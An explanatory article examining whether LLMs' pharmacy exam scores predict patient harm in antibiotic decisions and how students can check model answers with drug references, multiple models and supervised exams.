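An exam score can predict harm in this way only if four things are true. The exam questions have to resemble those that come up in practice. The model has to make mistakes at the same rate without a list of options. The pharmacist or doctor has to act on the wrong answers, and acting on them has to harm the patient.

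Yesil is inconsistent about how closely the exam questions resemble practice, and in the same article calls exam performance a poor proxy for real-world readiness. If that is right, the 10% error rate doesn't carry over to the clinic, where the true rate could be lower or much higher.

The share of answers that harm a patient is the product of three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

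$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{wrong}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{wrong and acted on})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is wrong 10% of the time, pharmacists catch 70% of its mistakes, and 20% of the uncaught mistakes harm a patient. Then 0.6% of its answers do harm. If the model is wrong 40% of the time, pharmacists catch 50% of its mistakes, and 25% of the uncaught mistakes do harm, the figure is 5%. An exam score is only indirect evidence of how often a model would be wrong in practice, and it is no evidence of how often pharmacists would catch the mistakes or how often the uncaught ones would harm patients.

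### What an exam leaves out

The earlier levofloxacin question, about a woman with a kidney infection, gave students every patient detail they needed to choose among four treatments.

Suppose the same woman arrives at a hospital with a fever and a pain in her side. The laboratory will need about two days to identify the bacterium and test drugs against it, but she needs an antibiotic today. The doctor has to choose one that will probably work, based on which bacteria usually cause kidney infections and how often they are resistant in that area. This is called empiric treatment. Many hospitals summarise their own laboratory results in a table called an antibiogram. If it shows that 30% of the hospital's *E. coli* resist levofloxacin, that drug is a poor first choice for a seriously ill patient, even if the textbook recommends it.

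The pharmacist also has to find out facts that the exam question provided. The woman's record may list only "penicillin allergy", which could mean anaphylaxis or a mild rash in childhood, so somebody has to ask her. A single creatinine result doesn't show whether her kidney function is steady, and the Cockcroft–Gault formula is unreliable when kidney function is changing quickly. She may take an antacid that blocks the absorption of levofloxacin tablets, or a heart medicine that is dangerous to combine with levofloxacin, and not think to mention either. An LLM can respond with questions about all this, but a user who types one short question may get a confident recommendation instead.

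LLMs seem to be worse when facts are still missing. Researchers at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham took 21 models through 29 standardised clinical cases step by step, and medical students scored the answers against a reference manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. With all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. All of them did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing the diagnoses worth testing for. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because markers can find more faults in a list of diagnoses than in a single one, but the models still did best on the step that most resembles an exam question.

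Missing information can also produce false alarms. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies, including one that asked an LLM to detect bloodstream infections caused by central lines (catheters in a large vein). When the model had only parts of the patients' records, it wrongly flagged 65% of the patients who had no such infection (a specificity of 35%). When the researchers supplied the missing parts, it wrongly flagged 25% (a specificity of 75%).

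A model's error rate also depends on how difficult the cases are. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini on cases at five levels of complexity. The models' diagnostic accuracy averaged 92% at the simplest level and 51% at the most complex. Their 8% error rate on the simplest cases is close to Yesil's 10%, but doctors are more likely to want a second opinion on hard cases, and the models misdiagnosed about half of the most complex ones.

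### Answers without options

A doctor who asks about a treatment doesn't supply four options with exactly one right answer. In studies by Nananukul and Kejriwal and by Bedi and colleagues, LLMs scored lower when researchers removed the options or replaced the right one.

*Let's Have a Chat* (Kufel, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of open questions in infectious disease pharmacy, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Two specialist pharmacists wrote 100 questions modelled on those that hospital doctors ask them, on topics that included the choice of drug, dosing, interactions, side effects and resistance. GPT-3.5 answered each question in a new conversation. Five other infectious disease pharmacists then rated every answer, which gave 500 ratings.

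The pharmacists rated the answers useful 209 times out of 500 (41.8%). The standard was strict, because an answer counted as useful only if the doctor would need no other source. On scales from 0 to 10, the median ratings were 7 for correctness, 8 for safety and 5 for completeness, where 5 meant that the answer contained half of what was needed. The typical answer was mostly right and fairly safe but left a lot out. A multiple-choice exam can't measure completeness, because the model only has to choose a letter.

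The 41.8% is a rough figure. The five pharmacists often disagreed about which answers were useful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.379.

The study classed 56 of the 100 questions as easy, meaning that guidelines or reference works readily give the answer, 32 as medium and 12 as hard. Conan MacDougall, one of the study's authors, nevertheless recalls the questions as difficult and cutting-edge in an interview, UCSF School of Pharmacy's *Preparing Pharmacy Students to Lead in the Age of AI*. The pharmacists rated GPT-3.5's answers useful only 46% of the time even on easy questions, and 35% on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

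According to MacDougall, other researchers repeated the test with a newer version of ChatGPT and found about 90% of the answers useful. The similarity to the scores in the November study is probably a coincidence, because giving a doctor everything necessary is a different standard from matching an answer key. But the improvement is large enough to make the 41.8% a bad guide to current models.

An open-ended answer about an antibiotic also has to include a dose and a duration, which exams often give in the answer options. *GP or ChatGPT?* scored dose and duration separately from the choice of drug. The table shows how often each model agreed with the US guidelines.

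| | Right antibiotic | Right dose and duration |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 100% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 50% |
| Copilot | 92% | 50% |
| Gemini | 83% | 8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 83% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 (smallest version) | 50% | 0% |

All six models did worse on dose and duration. The four general practitioners in the study, one from each country, got between 50% and 75% of these right when judged by their own national guidelines.

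Claude's results also varied by country. It gave the right dose and duration in 92% of the British cases and 8% of the Norwegian ones. Only 12 of the 24 invented patients needed an antibiotic, so these percentages probably represent 11 right answers for Britain and one for Norway. A single overall score would not have predicted either result.

### The same models on exams and real cases

The most direct way to test whether exam scores carry over to treatment decisions is to give the same models an exam and real cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Infectious Disease Decision-Making*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT-5, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash this way in October 2025. Three resident doctors preparing for China's qualifying exam in infectious diseases answered the same questions.

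The exam part had 250 practice questions. On the 207 recall questions and simple cases, the models scored between 87.4% and 92.3%, and the doctors 88.4%. The other 43 were complex cases with penalties for wrong choices. On these, the doctors earned 76.5% of the marks and the models between 54.5% and 66.5%, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

For the second part, the researchers used ten cases from their hospital in Hangzhou, including infections of the lungs, brain, spine and blood. The models and the doctors proposed diagnoses, tests and treatments. Three senior doctors then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

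The models ranked differently on the complex exam questions and on the treatment of real cases. ChatGPT-5 had the lowest score on the complex questions, 54.5%, and was the only model below the usual pass mark of 60%, but it had the highest safety rating for treatment, 4.8. Grok 3 scored highest on the complex questions but had the lowest treatment ratings, with 4.1 for accuracy and 4.4 for safety. None of the differences between models on the real cases was significant, and ten cases are too few for a reliable ranking. Still, the results are no evidence that the model with the best exam score would give the best treatment advice.

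One of the ten cases involved a patient with chronic lung disease who developed pneumonia after influenza and got worse despite antiviral and antibacterial drugs. This course should make a doctor suspect invasive aspergillosis, a mould infection of the lungs. It may affect 10–20% of critically ill influenza patients, and about half of those patients die. Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor Grok 3 listed it among its three most likely diagnoses.

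The researchers then gave the models further test results. The patient's level of antibodies against the mould was four times the upper limit of normal, and fluid from the lungs contained a small amount of the mould's DNA. Grok 3's answer still advised against immediate antifungal treatment unless the patient deteriorated or a scan showed typical signs. It reasonably cited the small amount of DNA and a negative result on another test for the mould. However, the patient had already deteriorated, so the answer's own condition for treatment seems to have been met.

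Average ratings can hide a mistake like this. Nine cases rated 5 and one rated 1 would average 4.6, which looks excellent.

The cases were also easier than real work in one respect, because the models didn't have to gather the facts. One senior doctor had summarised each case and a second had reviewed the summary.

On the simpler questions, 17 of ChatGPT-5's 26 mistakes were about tuberculosis, compared with 7 of 16 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Wu and colleagues suggest that models trained mainly on Western texts do worse on tuberculosis, which is much more common in China. This is plausible, but half of the doctors' 24 mistakes were also about tuberculosis, so these questions may have been hard, or there may have been many of them.

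In another Chinese study, Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSeek, DouBao and Qwen with an exam on national antibiotic guidelines and with 20 real prescriptions that contained mistakes. The models averaged 86 out of 100 on the exam and 92.3 on the prescriptions, according to Drug Topics' *Large Language Models Support Antimicrobial Stewardship Pharmacy Services* (2026). They were especially good at spotting contradictions, such as an antibiotic without a matching diagnosis, but often struggled with rules specific to an institution.

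This is good evidence that practical tasks aren't always harder for LLMs than exams. But all 20 prescriptions were faulty, so the test couldn't measure how often the models flag a good one. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 prescriptions, of which 100 are faulty. A model that catches 92 of these and also flags 10% of the other 900 would flag 182 prescriptions, 90 of which are good.

### How harmful are the mistakes?

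*AI chatbots ‘insufficient’ source for meds info* (Paola, 2026) reports on a study that compared answers from Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini with those of a medicines information service, where specialist pharmacists answer questions about drugs. The chatbots' answers were "typically suboptimal", but most carried a low risk of harm.

*A real-world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries*, a 2024 conference abstract that appears to describe the same research, reports that only six of 40 answers were correct and detailed enough for a pharmacist to start managing the patient. Most of the others were incomplete. By Yesil's reasoning, an error rate of 85% should have been very dangerous, but the assessors rated 34 of the 40 answers as low-risk and none as high-risk.

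Twelve of the 40 chatbot answers prompted the pharmacists to look again at the service's own answers, which could have improved those answers.

Forty answers are too few to rule out rare but serious mistakes. The true share of high-risk answers could be as high as about 9%, by the Wilson formula. The final study may report slightly different figures.

Other research has found dangerous advice more often. Gorenshtein and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 wrote plans for 44 real patients with bloodstream infections. Its initial choice of antibiotic was appropriate for 64% of them, and 16% of its plans were potentially harmful. Some recommended a drug that didn't work against the patient's bacterium, and others left the source of the infection untreated, such as an abscess that needs draining. In a study of 84 positive blood cultures, 13% of the LLMs' recommendations were harmful or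 inadequate, compared with 4% of the experts'. Most of these errors were failures to order a heart ultrasound when the infection might have spread there.

These figures best support Yesil's forecast, since they are close to 10% and concern treatment. However, the models are old, and an error rate is different from a rate of harm. GPT-4's first choice of antibiotic was inappropriate for 36% of the 44 patients, more than twice the share of plans that were potentially harmful. Even that smaller share reflects experts' judgement of what would have happened if somebody had followed the plans.

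Some mistakes could kill patients. In another example from the review, GPT-3.5 planned the treatment of cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain that mostly affects people with HIV. It recommended starting HIV drugs within two weeks, although a randomised trial had shown that starting them this early increases deaths. The advice is easy to believe because doctors usually want to start HIV treatment as soon as possible.

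Tools designed for clinicians can make dangerous mistakes too. OpenEvidence is a medical search and decision-support tool that almost two thirds of US physicians use, according to its developer. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes mistakes that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the university found in OpenEvidence's advice on medicines. The tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine, and it answered a question about managing a miscarriage with research that didn't apply.

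Neither mistake concerned an infection, but both kinds could also happen with antibiotics. Several antibiotics, such as gentamicin, can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is too high. The two examples don't show how often such mistakes happen, and there is little other research. In July 2026, Pharmacy Times (2026) reported that a search of PubMed, the main database of medical papers, had found only two studies of the accuracy of OpenEvidence's drug information.

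### Do clinicians catch the mistakes?

Yesil's warning is about clinicians who rely on an LLM without checking its answers. A careful clinician might correct the model, or the model might remind the clinician of something. Wu and colleagues compared the resident doctors' decisions on the ten real cases with and without help from LLMs. These are the average ratings out of 5:

| | Accuracy | Completeness |
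|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| LLMs alone | 4.48 | 4.60 |
| Doctors with LLMs | 4.67 | 4.90 |

Doctors with LLMs had the highest ratings for both accuracy and completeness. The difference in completeness was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.19). The models tended to give long, detailed answers, while the doctors gave short ones with the key points. The simplest explanation is that the doctors used the models' answers as a checklist and added points they had forgotten.

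This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that patients would be better off. A more complete plan may include tests the patient doesn't need. If the doctors first answered each case alone and then again with a model, some of the gain could come from considering the case twice. They also knew that experts would rate their decisions, so they may have been more careful than a tired doctor at the end of a shift.

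A wrong dose is easier to catch than a missing diagnosis. A pharmacist who knows levofloxacin will notice a dose that is four times too high because the number is written down. But a doctor who reads a sensible plan for bacterial pneumonia will see nothing wrong with it unless they have already thought of aspergillosis.

The models' warnings may not help either. In the study by Kufel and colleagues, GPT-3.5 recommended consulting a specialist or another health professional in 67 of its 100 answers. It did so for 63% of the easy questions and 75% of the hard ones. That difference was not significant, so a doctor couldn't have used the warning to decide which answers to check.

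MacDougall raises the same problem with the newer version and asks, if 10% of its answers are still wrong, "Who decides which 10 percent?" Somebody with a lot of expertise has to check the answers, but the people with the most reason to ask a chatbot are those with no specialist nearby.

Hospitals can reduce this risk by using the model differently. In one arrangement MacDougall describes, an AI system scans all the antibiotic prescriptions in a hospital and flags patients who might benefit from a review. A pharmacist then reviews the flagged cases and decides whether to change anything. An unnecessary flag takes up some of the pharmacist's time. A missed case usually leaves the patient no worse off than without the system, as long as pharmacists keep looking at patients it hasn't flagged.

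### Compared with doctors

A 10% error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often doctors are wrong. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) compared an OpenAI model's choice of antibiotics with what doctors had prescribed for the first 24 hours of 493 admissions to a Bucharest hospital. The admissions took place between 2020 and 2024, and most were for pneumonia. The model was given a structured summary of each admission and the hospital's own data on resistance. It made its choices long after the patients had been treated, so they had no effect on anyone's care.

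The main outcome was the use of carbapenems, other broad-spectrum drugs against *Pseudomonas*, or drugs against MRSA without a documented reason. Hospitals try to save these powerful antibiotics for patients who are severely ill or likely to have resistant bacteria, because every use favours resistance. The doctors chose them without a documented reason for 84 patients (17.0%), and the model did so for 24 (4.9%).

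The comparison favours the model in several ways. A doctor may have chosen a stronger drug because the patient looked very ill, but if nobody wrote this down, the researchers counted the choice as unjustified. Some of the information in the summaries may have entered the record after the doctor prescribed. LLMs also tend to follow guidelines, and the rules resembled guidelines. Avoiding powerful antibiotics is only good if the weaker ones treat the infection.

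The researchers could check this for 158 patients whose bacteria the laboratory had identified and tested. The model's choice was active against the bacterium in 110 of them (70%), and the doctors' choice in 97 (61%). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035). These patients weren't a random sample, since doctors take more cultures from some patients than others. But the result makes it less likely that the model simply undertreated people.

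It also shows that a 10% error rate means little by itself, because nobody can be right every time before the laboratory results arrive. On this measure the model was wrong for 30% of the patients, three times the rate that worries Yesil, and it still did better than the doctors.

The model also recommended no antibiotic for five patients whom the doctors had treated, and the study can't show whether that would have been safe. Its recommendations broke the rules for 16 patients whose doctors had followed them.

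In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, the company's AI system outscored physicians on simulated diagnostic cases, which is further evidence that doctors aren't always better. The result is relevant here because finding the right diagnosis is a large part of treating an infection. But a simulated case can't contain everything a doctor notices at the bedside, and even after a correct diagnosis, clinicians must still choose the drug, dose and duration.

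How well a model compares with doctors depends on which doctors are chosen. In the older studies in the review by Gorenshtein and colleagues, LLMs gave harmful or inadequate advice 13–16% of the time, compared with 1–4% for infectious disease experts. The doctors in Bucharest worked in a general internal medicine department. A model could easily be worse than a specialist but better than the doctor who would otherwise decide alone at night. The Bucharest model also had the local resistance data, which most people who ask a chatbot a question don't provide.

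None of these comparisons measured what happened to patients who received an LLM's advice. Antonie and colleagues suggest first running the model in real time while hiding its recommendations from the doctors, to see whether it is reliable with the information available at the time. If it is, doctors could use it as a second opinion, and hospitals could compare care with and without it in a randomised trial. Such a trial would count deaths, transfers to intensive care and side effects, and so measure the harm that Yesil tries to predict from an exam.

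## Using the models to study pharmacy

Students are less likely than pharmacists to notice when an LLM gives a wrong answer, because they mostly ask about things they haven't learned yet. The five models in the November study were right about 90% of the time. At that rate, one answer in ten is wrong, and the wording may not show which.

### Fifty practice questions

Suppose a student has 50 practice questions without an answer key and accepts whatever a model answers. At 90% accuracy, the student would learn five wrong answers on average, and between two and eight about 91% of the time. The chance that all 50 answers are right is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

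The errors would probably cluster in the areas where the models did worst. For example, if 10 of the 50 questions involve drawings of molecules or complicated cases, and the model gets 70% of those and 95% of the other 40 right, its overall accuracy is still 90%, but three of its five errors are in those 10 questions.

Students also choose what to ask. Someone who knows the standard treatments but can't tell a penicillin from a cephalosporin will mostly ask about structures. On 50 questions of the harder kind, a model would make 15 errors. A student who turns to a model only when stuck could therefore see an error rate well above 10%.

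Students can use an official answer key to catch a model's wrong answers, but not a bad explanation for a correct answer. When the model writes the practice questions itself, there is no official key. If it has the wrong dosing interval for levofloxacin, the question, answer and explanation may all contain the same error.

### The model's own confidence

The easiest check is to ask the model how sure it is. Balaban and colleagues did this in their study of the Turkish Pharmacy Specialty Examination, which selects candidates for specialist training. They put 84 public questions from 2017 to 2025 to three models, each in a new session, and asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with every answer. The models scored between 89% and 93%. The percentages that Balaban and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

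| | Wrong answers | Wrong answers rated 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 4 |

The three models gave 16 of their 23 wrong answers a confidence rating of 5, the highest possible. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but a student who trusted every answer rated 5 would have learned most of the mistakes.

A lower rating could still be a useful warning if the models seldom gave one to a right answer. Suppose they gave one to 10% of their 229 right answers. The student would then have 30 answers to look up, seven of them wrong, whereas looking up 30 answers at random would catch about three mistakes. But the error rate among the answers the student didn't check would still be 7%, compared with 9% at the start.

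ChatGPT-5.1 also wrote the simplest explanations by two of the study's three readability measures. Clear writing helps students follow an explanation, but it also makes a wrong one easier to believe.

A model could also decline to answer when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead, using a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

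These percentages cover only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so they aren't overall error rates, and a student also needs to know how many such questions there were. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 59% of the rest wrongly gives about six wrong answers and leaves four questions unanswered. Another that answers 70 correctly and 4% of the rest wrongly gives about one wrong answer and leaves 29 unanswered. The second model is safer to learn from, but the student has to look up many more answers elsewhere.

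Multiple-choice questions may encourage guessing, because a model can always pick a letter. In the Spanish medical school exams, the models answered every question despite the penalty for wrong answers. A student who wants to find out whether a model is guessing might do better to leave out the options and add that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

### Asking several models

Five models that each get 10% of questions wrong seem to offer a much stronger check. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about one question in 100,000 (0.1⁵). A student who asked 50 questions a day would come across one of these about once every five and a half years.

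But the errors aren't independent, because the models learned from many of the same texts. For example, older guidelines recommended metronidazole for mild *Clostridioides difficile* bowel infections, but newer American ones prefer fidaxomicin or vancomycin. Several models could repeat the older advice because it appears in many older textbooks and websites. An option that looks right for a superficial reason can also mislead several models at once.

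Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 general knowledge questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. More accurate models therefore aren't necessarily better checks on each other.

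Larger groups of models also all miss some of the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 15 models from nine companies 480 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The best model scored 92.3%, but all 15 got the same 16 questions (3.3%) wrong. In the medical test by Nananukul and Kejriwal, all twelve models missed about 3.5% of the questions, or 1.4% excluding questions with doubtful answer keys.

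A small change to the calculation allows for shared errors. Let *s* be the share of questions that mislead every model, and *e* each model's error rate on the rest, where the errors are independent. Then

$$P(\text{all five wrong}) = s + (1 - s)\,e^5$$

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a plausible value for *s*. A panel of models gave unanimous answers that were marked wrong on six of 198 science questions, and closer inspection confirmed four of these, or 2% of all the questions, as real errors. Each came from a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared. If *s* is 2% and each model is still wrong 10% of the time overall, *e* is about 8.2%. The chance that all five are wrong is then 2.0%, or one in 50, which is 2,000 times the first estimate.

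Agreement among the models is still useful. With these numbers, all five would be right on about 32 of the student's 50 questions and all wrong on one. The student could accept the 33 unanimous answers, with an error rate of 3% instead of 10%, and look up the other 17. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) tested 34 models on radiology questions and found a similar pattern. Correct majorities typically included 88% of the models and were larger than wrong ones, but some large majorities were wrong.

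Few students will ask five models, and the gain from comparing only two is smaller. Suppose each is wrong on five of the 50 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on three. They disagree on four questions, and looking those up exposes two of the first model's five mistakes but not the three that both models made. On the Japanese pharmacist exam, the leading models of 2024 often missed different questions, so comparing two of them might have caught more mistakes.

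When models disagree, a student is better off checking a reference book than going with the majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models. The vote got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a different answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. These results may not carry over to pharmacy, partly because training data may cover Colombian law thinly, but national treatment guidelines could cause similar trouble.

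If a student pastes one model's answer into another and asks for comments, the second model may simply agree with the first. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) compared consultation of this general kind with a simple vote among separate answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, consultation was less accurate than the vote with all three models tested, by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points. A student who wants a second opinion is better off putting the original question to the second model in a new conversation.

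Asking the same model the question again is an even weaker check. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a small open model answer medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions but were wrong on 100 of these (13.4%). A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but repetition can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, similarly found from 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions that a model's agreement with itself is a sign of accuracy only under some conditions.

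Wang and colleagues also challenged the unanimous answers by having the system search for evidence against each one and then asking the model again. Wrong answers changed between 14% and 27% of the time, and right ones between 3% and 6%. A student can do something similar by asking a model for the best case against its answer. If the answer changes, that is a good reason to look the question up, but most of the wrong answers in the study stayed the same.

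### Looking it up

Drug references are a better check because they don't depend on what a model learned in training. A student can find the 48-hour dosing interval for levofloxacin in the prescribing information in a minute or two.

Software can also give the model the reference. Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DrugRAG* with 141 multiple-choice questions from a preparation course for the North American pharmacist licensing exam. In their system, OpenAI's o3 first reduces the question to three to six key medical terms. The system sends these to Medical Chat, a commercial AI tool for medical questions, which draws on drug databases and returns up to 200 words on topics such as uses, dose limits and contraindications. The model being tested then receives the question, this text and an instruction to base its answer on the text.

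| | Model alone | With drug information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 46% | 67% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 (8B) | 46% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 61% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 84% |

All five models improved, by 7 to 21 percentage points. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the least, about ten questions. Kazemzadeh and colleagues reasonably suggest that small models gained the most because they lacked more facts.

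The experiment is weaker evidence for drug references than it looks. Medical Chat is itself a language model, and it scored 85% on the same 141 questions without help, more than any of the five models scored with its help. o3, which chose the search terms, scored 89%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from two stronger models supplying hints to a weaker one, and the researchers acknowledge that using Medical Chat in both roles may be circular. A fairer test would retrieve text directly from a drug database. The researchers considered several open databases but decided that these lacked the clinical synthesis the questions required.

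The results also don't show how much the retrieved information would help a student who uses a good model. GPT-5 scored 92% without it, and Kazemzadeh and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 with it. Gemini 3 Pro still missed about 23 questions when given the retrieved information.

References help with some mistakes more than others. Several models confused Tavist, a brand of the allergy drug clemastine, with Tavist ND, which contains loratadine. A student can quickly check this in a drug database. Smaller models also failed to recall formulas, mixed up units and made arithmetic mistakes, and the student needs a calculator for these.

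A reference also won't contain the answer to a whole patient case. For the woman with the kidney infection, the student would have to check the allergy, the kidney function and the dosing interval separately. This takes longer than reading the model's explanation, but it is most of what the question is meant to teach. Students still need to check answers from tools that search the literature for them, since one such tool, OpenEvidence, gave a dangerous dose.

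A student can't check everything a model says, so it makes sense to start with doses, interactions, first-choice treatments and anything the model read from a picture. Mistakes about the first three can harm patients later, or the right answer can change between countries and years, and many models are weakest at reading pictures.

### What educators recommend

Educators disagree less about AI than some of their headlines suggest. In *Using generative AI to support revision and learning*, published in The Pharmaceutical Journal, Marshall (2026) presents AI as a powerful aid. Students can have a chatbot summarise guidelines, make flash cards, write mock exams or play a patient who needs advice on an inhaler. Marshall recommends treating the output as a starting point, checking it against verified sources, and reading a summary before the full guideline, not in place of it. Marshall also concedes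 that students who let AI make their notes may lose the benefit of making them, since selecting and condensing the material helps people learn it.

Marshall's article recommends practice questions, which are an effective way to study, although the research it cites for this dates from 2013, long before chatbots could write them. It also suggests converting notes into formats for "visual" or "auditory" learners, but psychologists have found little evidence that matching lessons to such styles improves learning.

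Vikrambhai (2026) argues for caution in *The Hidden Dangers of AI Overreliance for BPharm Students*, a Pharmacy Times article describing students at Indian pharmacy colleges who can produce a 1,000-word paper on drugs and receptors within minutes. Vikrambhai worries that students who use AI instead of learning the foundations will lose critical thinking and laboratory skills, and that patients will eventually suffer. But Vikrambhai accepts that careful use can be highly effective, so the disagreement with Marshall is mainly about how many students will be careful.

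Sonya Collins's *Pharmacy education is shifting in the age of generative AI*, published by the American Pharmacists Association in November 2025, distinguishes three problems, drawing on a medical review by Abdulnour and colleagues. "De-skilling" is losing a skill one already had, "never-skilling" is failing to develop it, and "mis-skilling" is learning something wrong from a faulty answer. More accurate models would reduce mis-skilling but could make never-skilling worse, because a student who nearly always gets a right answer from the model has less reason to practise.

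The educators Collins interviewed use AI where a mistake matters less. At the University of Iowa, Laura Knockel has students give advice on nonprescription medicines to a chatbot playing a role, such as a parent whose daughter has a fever. The student supplies the pharmacy knowledge, and the chatbot is less predictable than a classmate reading the role. Timothy Aungst, of Massachusetts College of Pharmacy and Health Sciences, compares giving students AI too early with giving a child a calculator before teaching addition.

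Avoiding AI altogether also has a drawback, because graduates who have never caught a model's mistake may be poor at doing so when a patient is involved. *Producing 'AI-competent graduates'* (Paola, 2026) reports researchers' view that pharmacists already work alongside AI systems and that teaching has to keep up.

### Effects on learning

Experiments are needed to show whether students learn more or less with AI, and neither Marshall nor Collins reports one that compared students' later exam results. *Transforming Student Revision* (2026) examines the use of AI to make revision materials and concludes that it works best as a supplement. That finding is about the materials, which may be good without improving students' memory.

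The closest measured result comes from a randomised trial of physicians, which Wang and colleagues cite. Physicians who saw wrong LLM suggestions lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy, even though they had been trained in using AI and were free to ignore it. The trial supports the worry about judgment, at least when the model is wrong, but it measured decisions made with the AI present, not what the doctors had learned. Students know less than physicians, so wrong suggestions might affect them more.

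A trial in a pharmacy course would be simple to design. Teachers could randomly assign students to revise antibiotics for the same number of hours with a chatbot, with a chatbot and a drug reference, or with their usual materials. A few weeks later, all students would sit a supervised exam without AI. Practice scores would be a poor substitute for the exam, since a student can do very well on practice questions by copying the chatbot's answers.

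### Unsupervised exams

High model scores make it easier to cheat on exams that students take at home. A student can photograph a question and get an answer in seconds. This would have been a bad idea with ChatGPT 3.5, which did far worse than the students in the University of Arizona Health Sciences study. The best models of 2026 would get nearly everything right, and the November study suggests that even GPT-4o mini would earn a high mark, so cheating doesn't require an expensive subscription.

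A high mark on an unsupervised multiple-choice exam is weak evidence that a student knows the subject, because the student may have copied from a model. If 30 students in a class of 100 copied and all scored above 90%, and 15 of the other 70 scored that high on their own, two thirds of the top marks would belong to students who copied, and the teacher couldn't tell which ones. Matching wrong answers would be poor evidence of copying, because students share misconceptions too. A student who consulted a model on only the five hardest questions would be even harder to detect.

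The best models in *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* had little trouble with the kinds of questions the models did badly on in November, such as drawings of molecules and long cases. Teachers might have been able to respond in 2024 by writing more of these questions, but an exam built around the weaknesses of older models would now penalise students with older models and honest students who find such questions hard. Safety refusals don't protect exams either, because a student whose model refuses a question can switch to another model.

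The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacy in Great Britain, requires staff to know enough about AI to ensure that assessments "test a learner's actual ability" (*The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy education and training*, 2026). It asks course providers how they can be sure of this, but leaves the choice of method to the schools. It lists overreliance and the loss of core skills among the risks, and expects schools to give students fair access to AI.

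Exams that count towards a degree are best held in a supervised room without phones or internet access, where the 227 questions would work as well as before. Schools can keep online quizzes for practice, for few or no marks, so that students have little to gain by cheating. They can also follow written work with a short conversation. For example, a student who chose levofloxacin every 48 hours should be able to say what would change if the patient's creatinine fell to 0.8.

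Supervised exams can also test how well students check AI answers. An examiner could print a model's recommendation of levofloxacin every 24 hours for the same woman, with its fluent explanation, and give students a drug reference and ten minutes to find the mistake.
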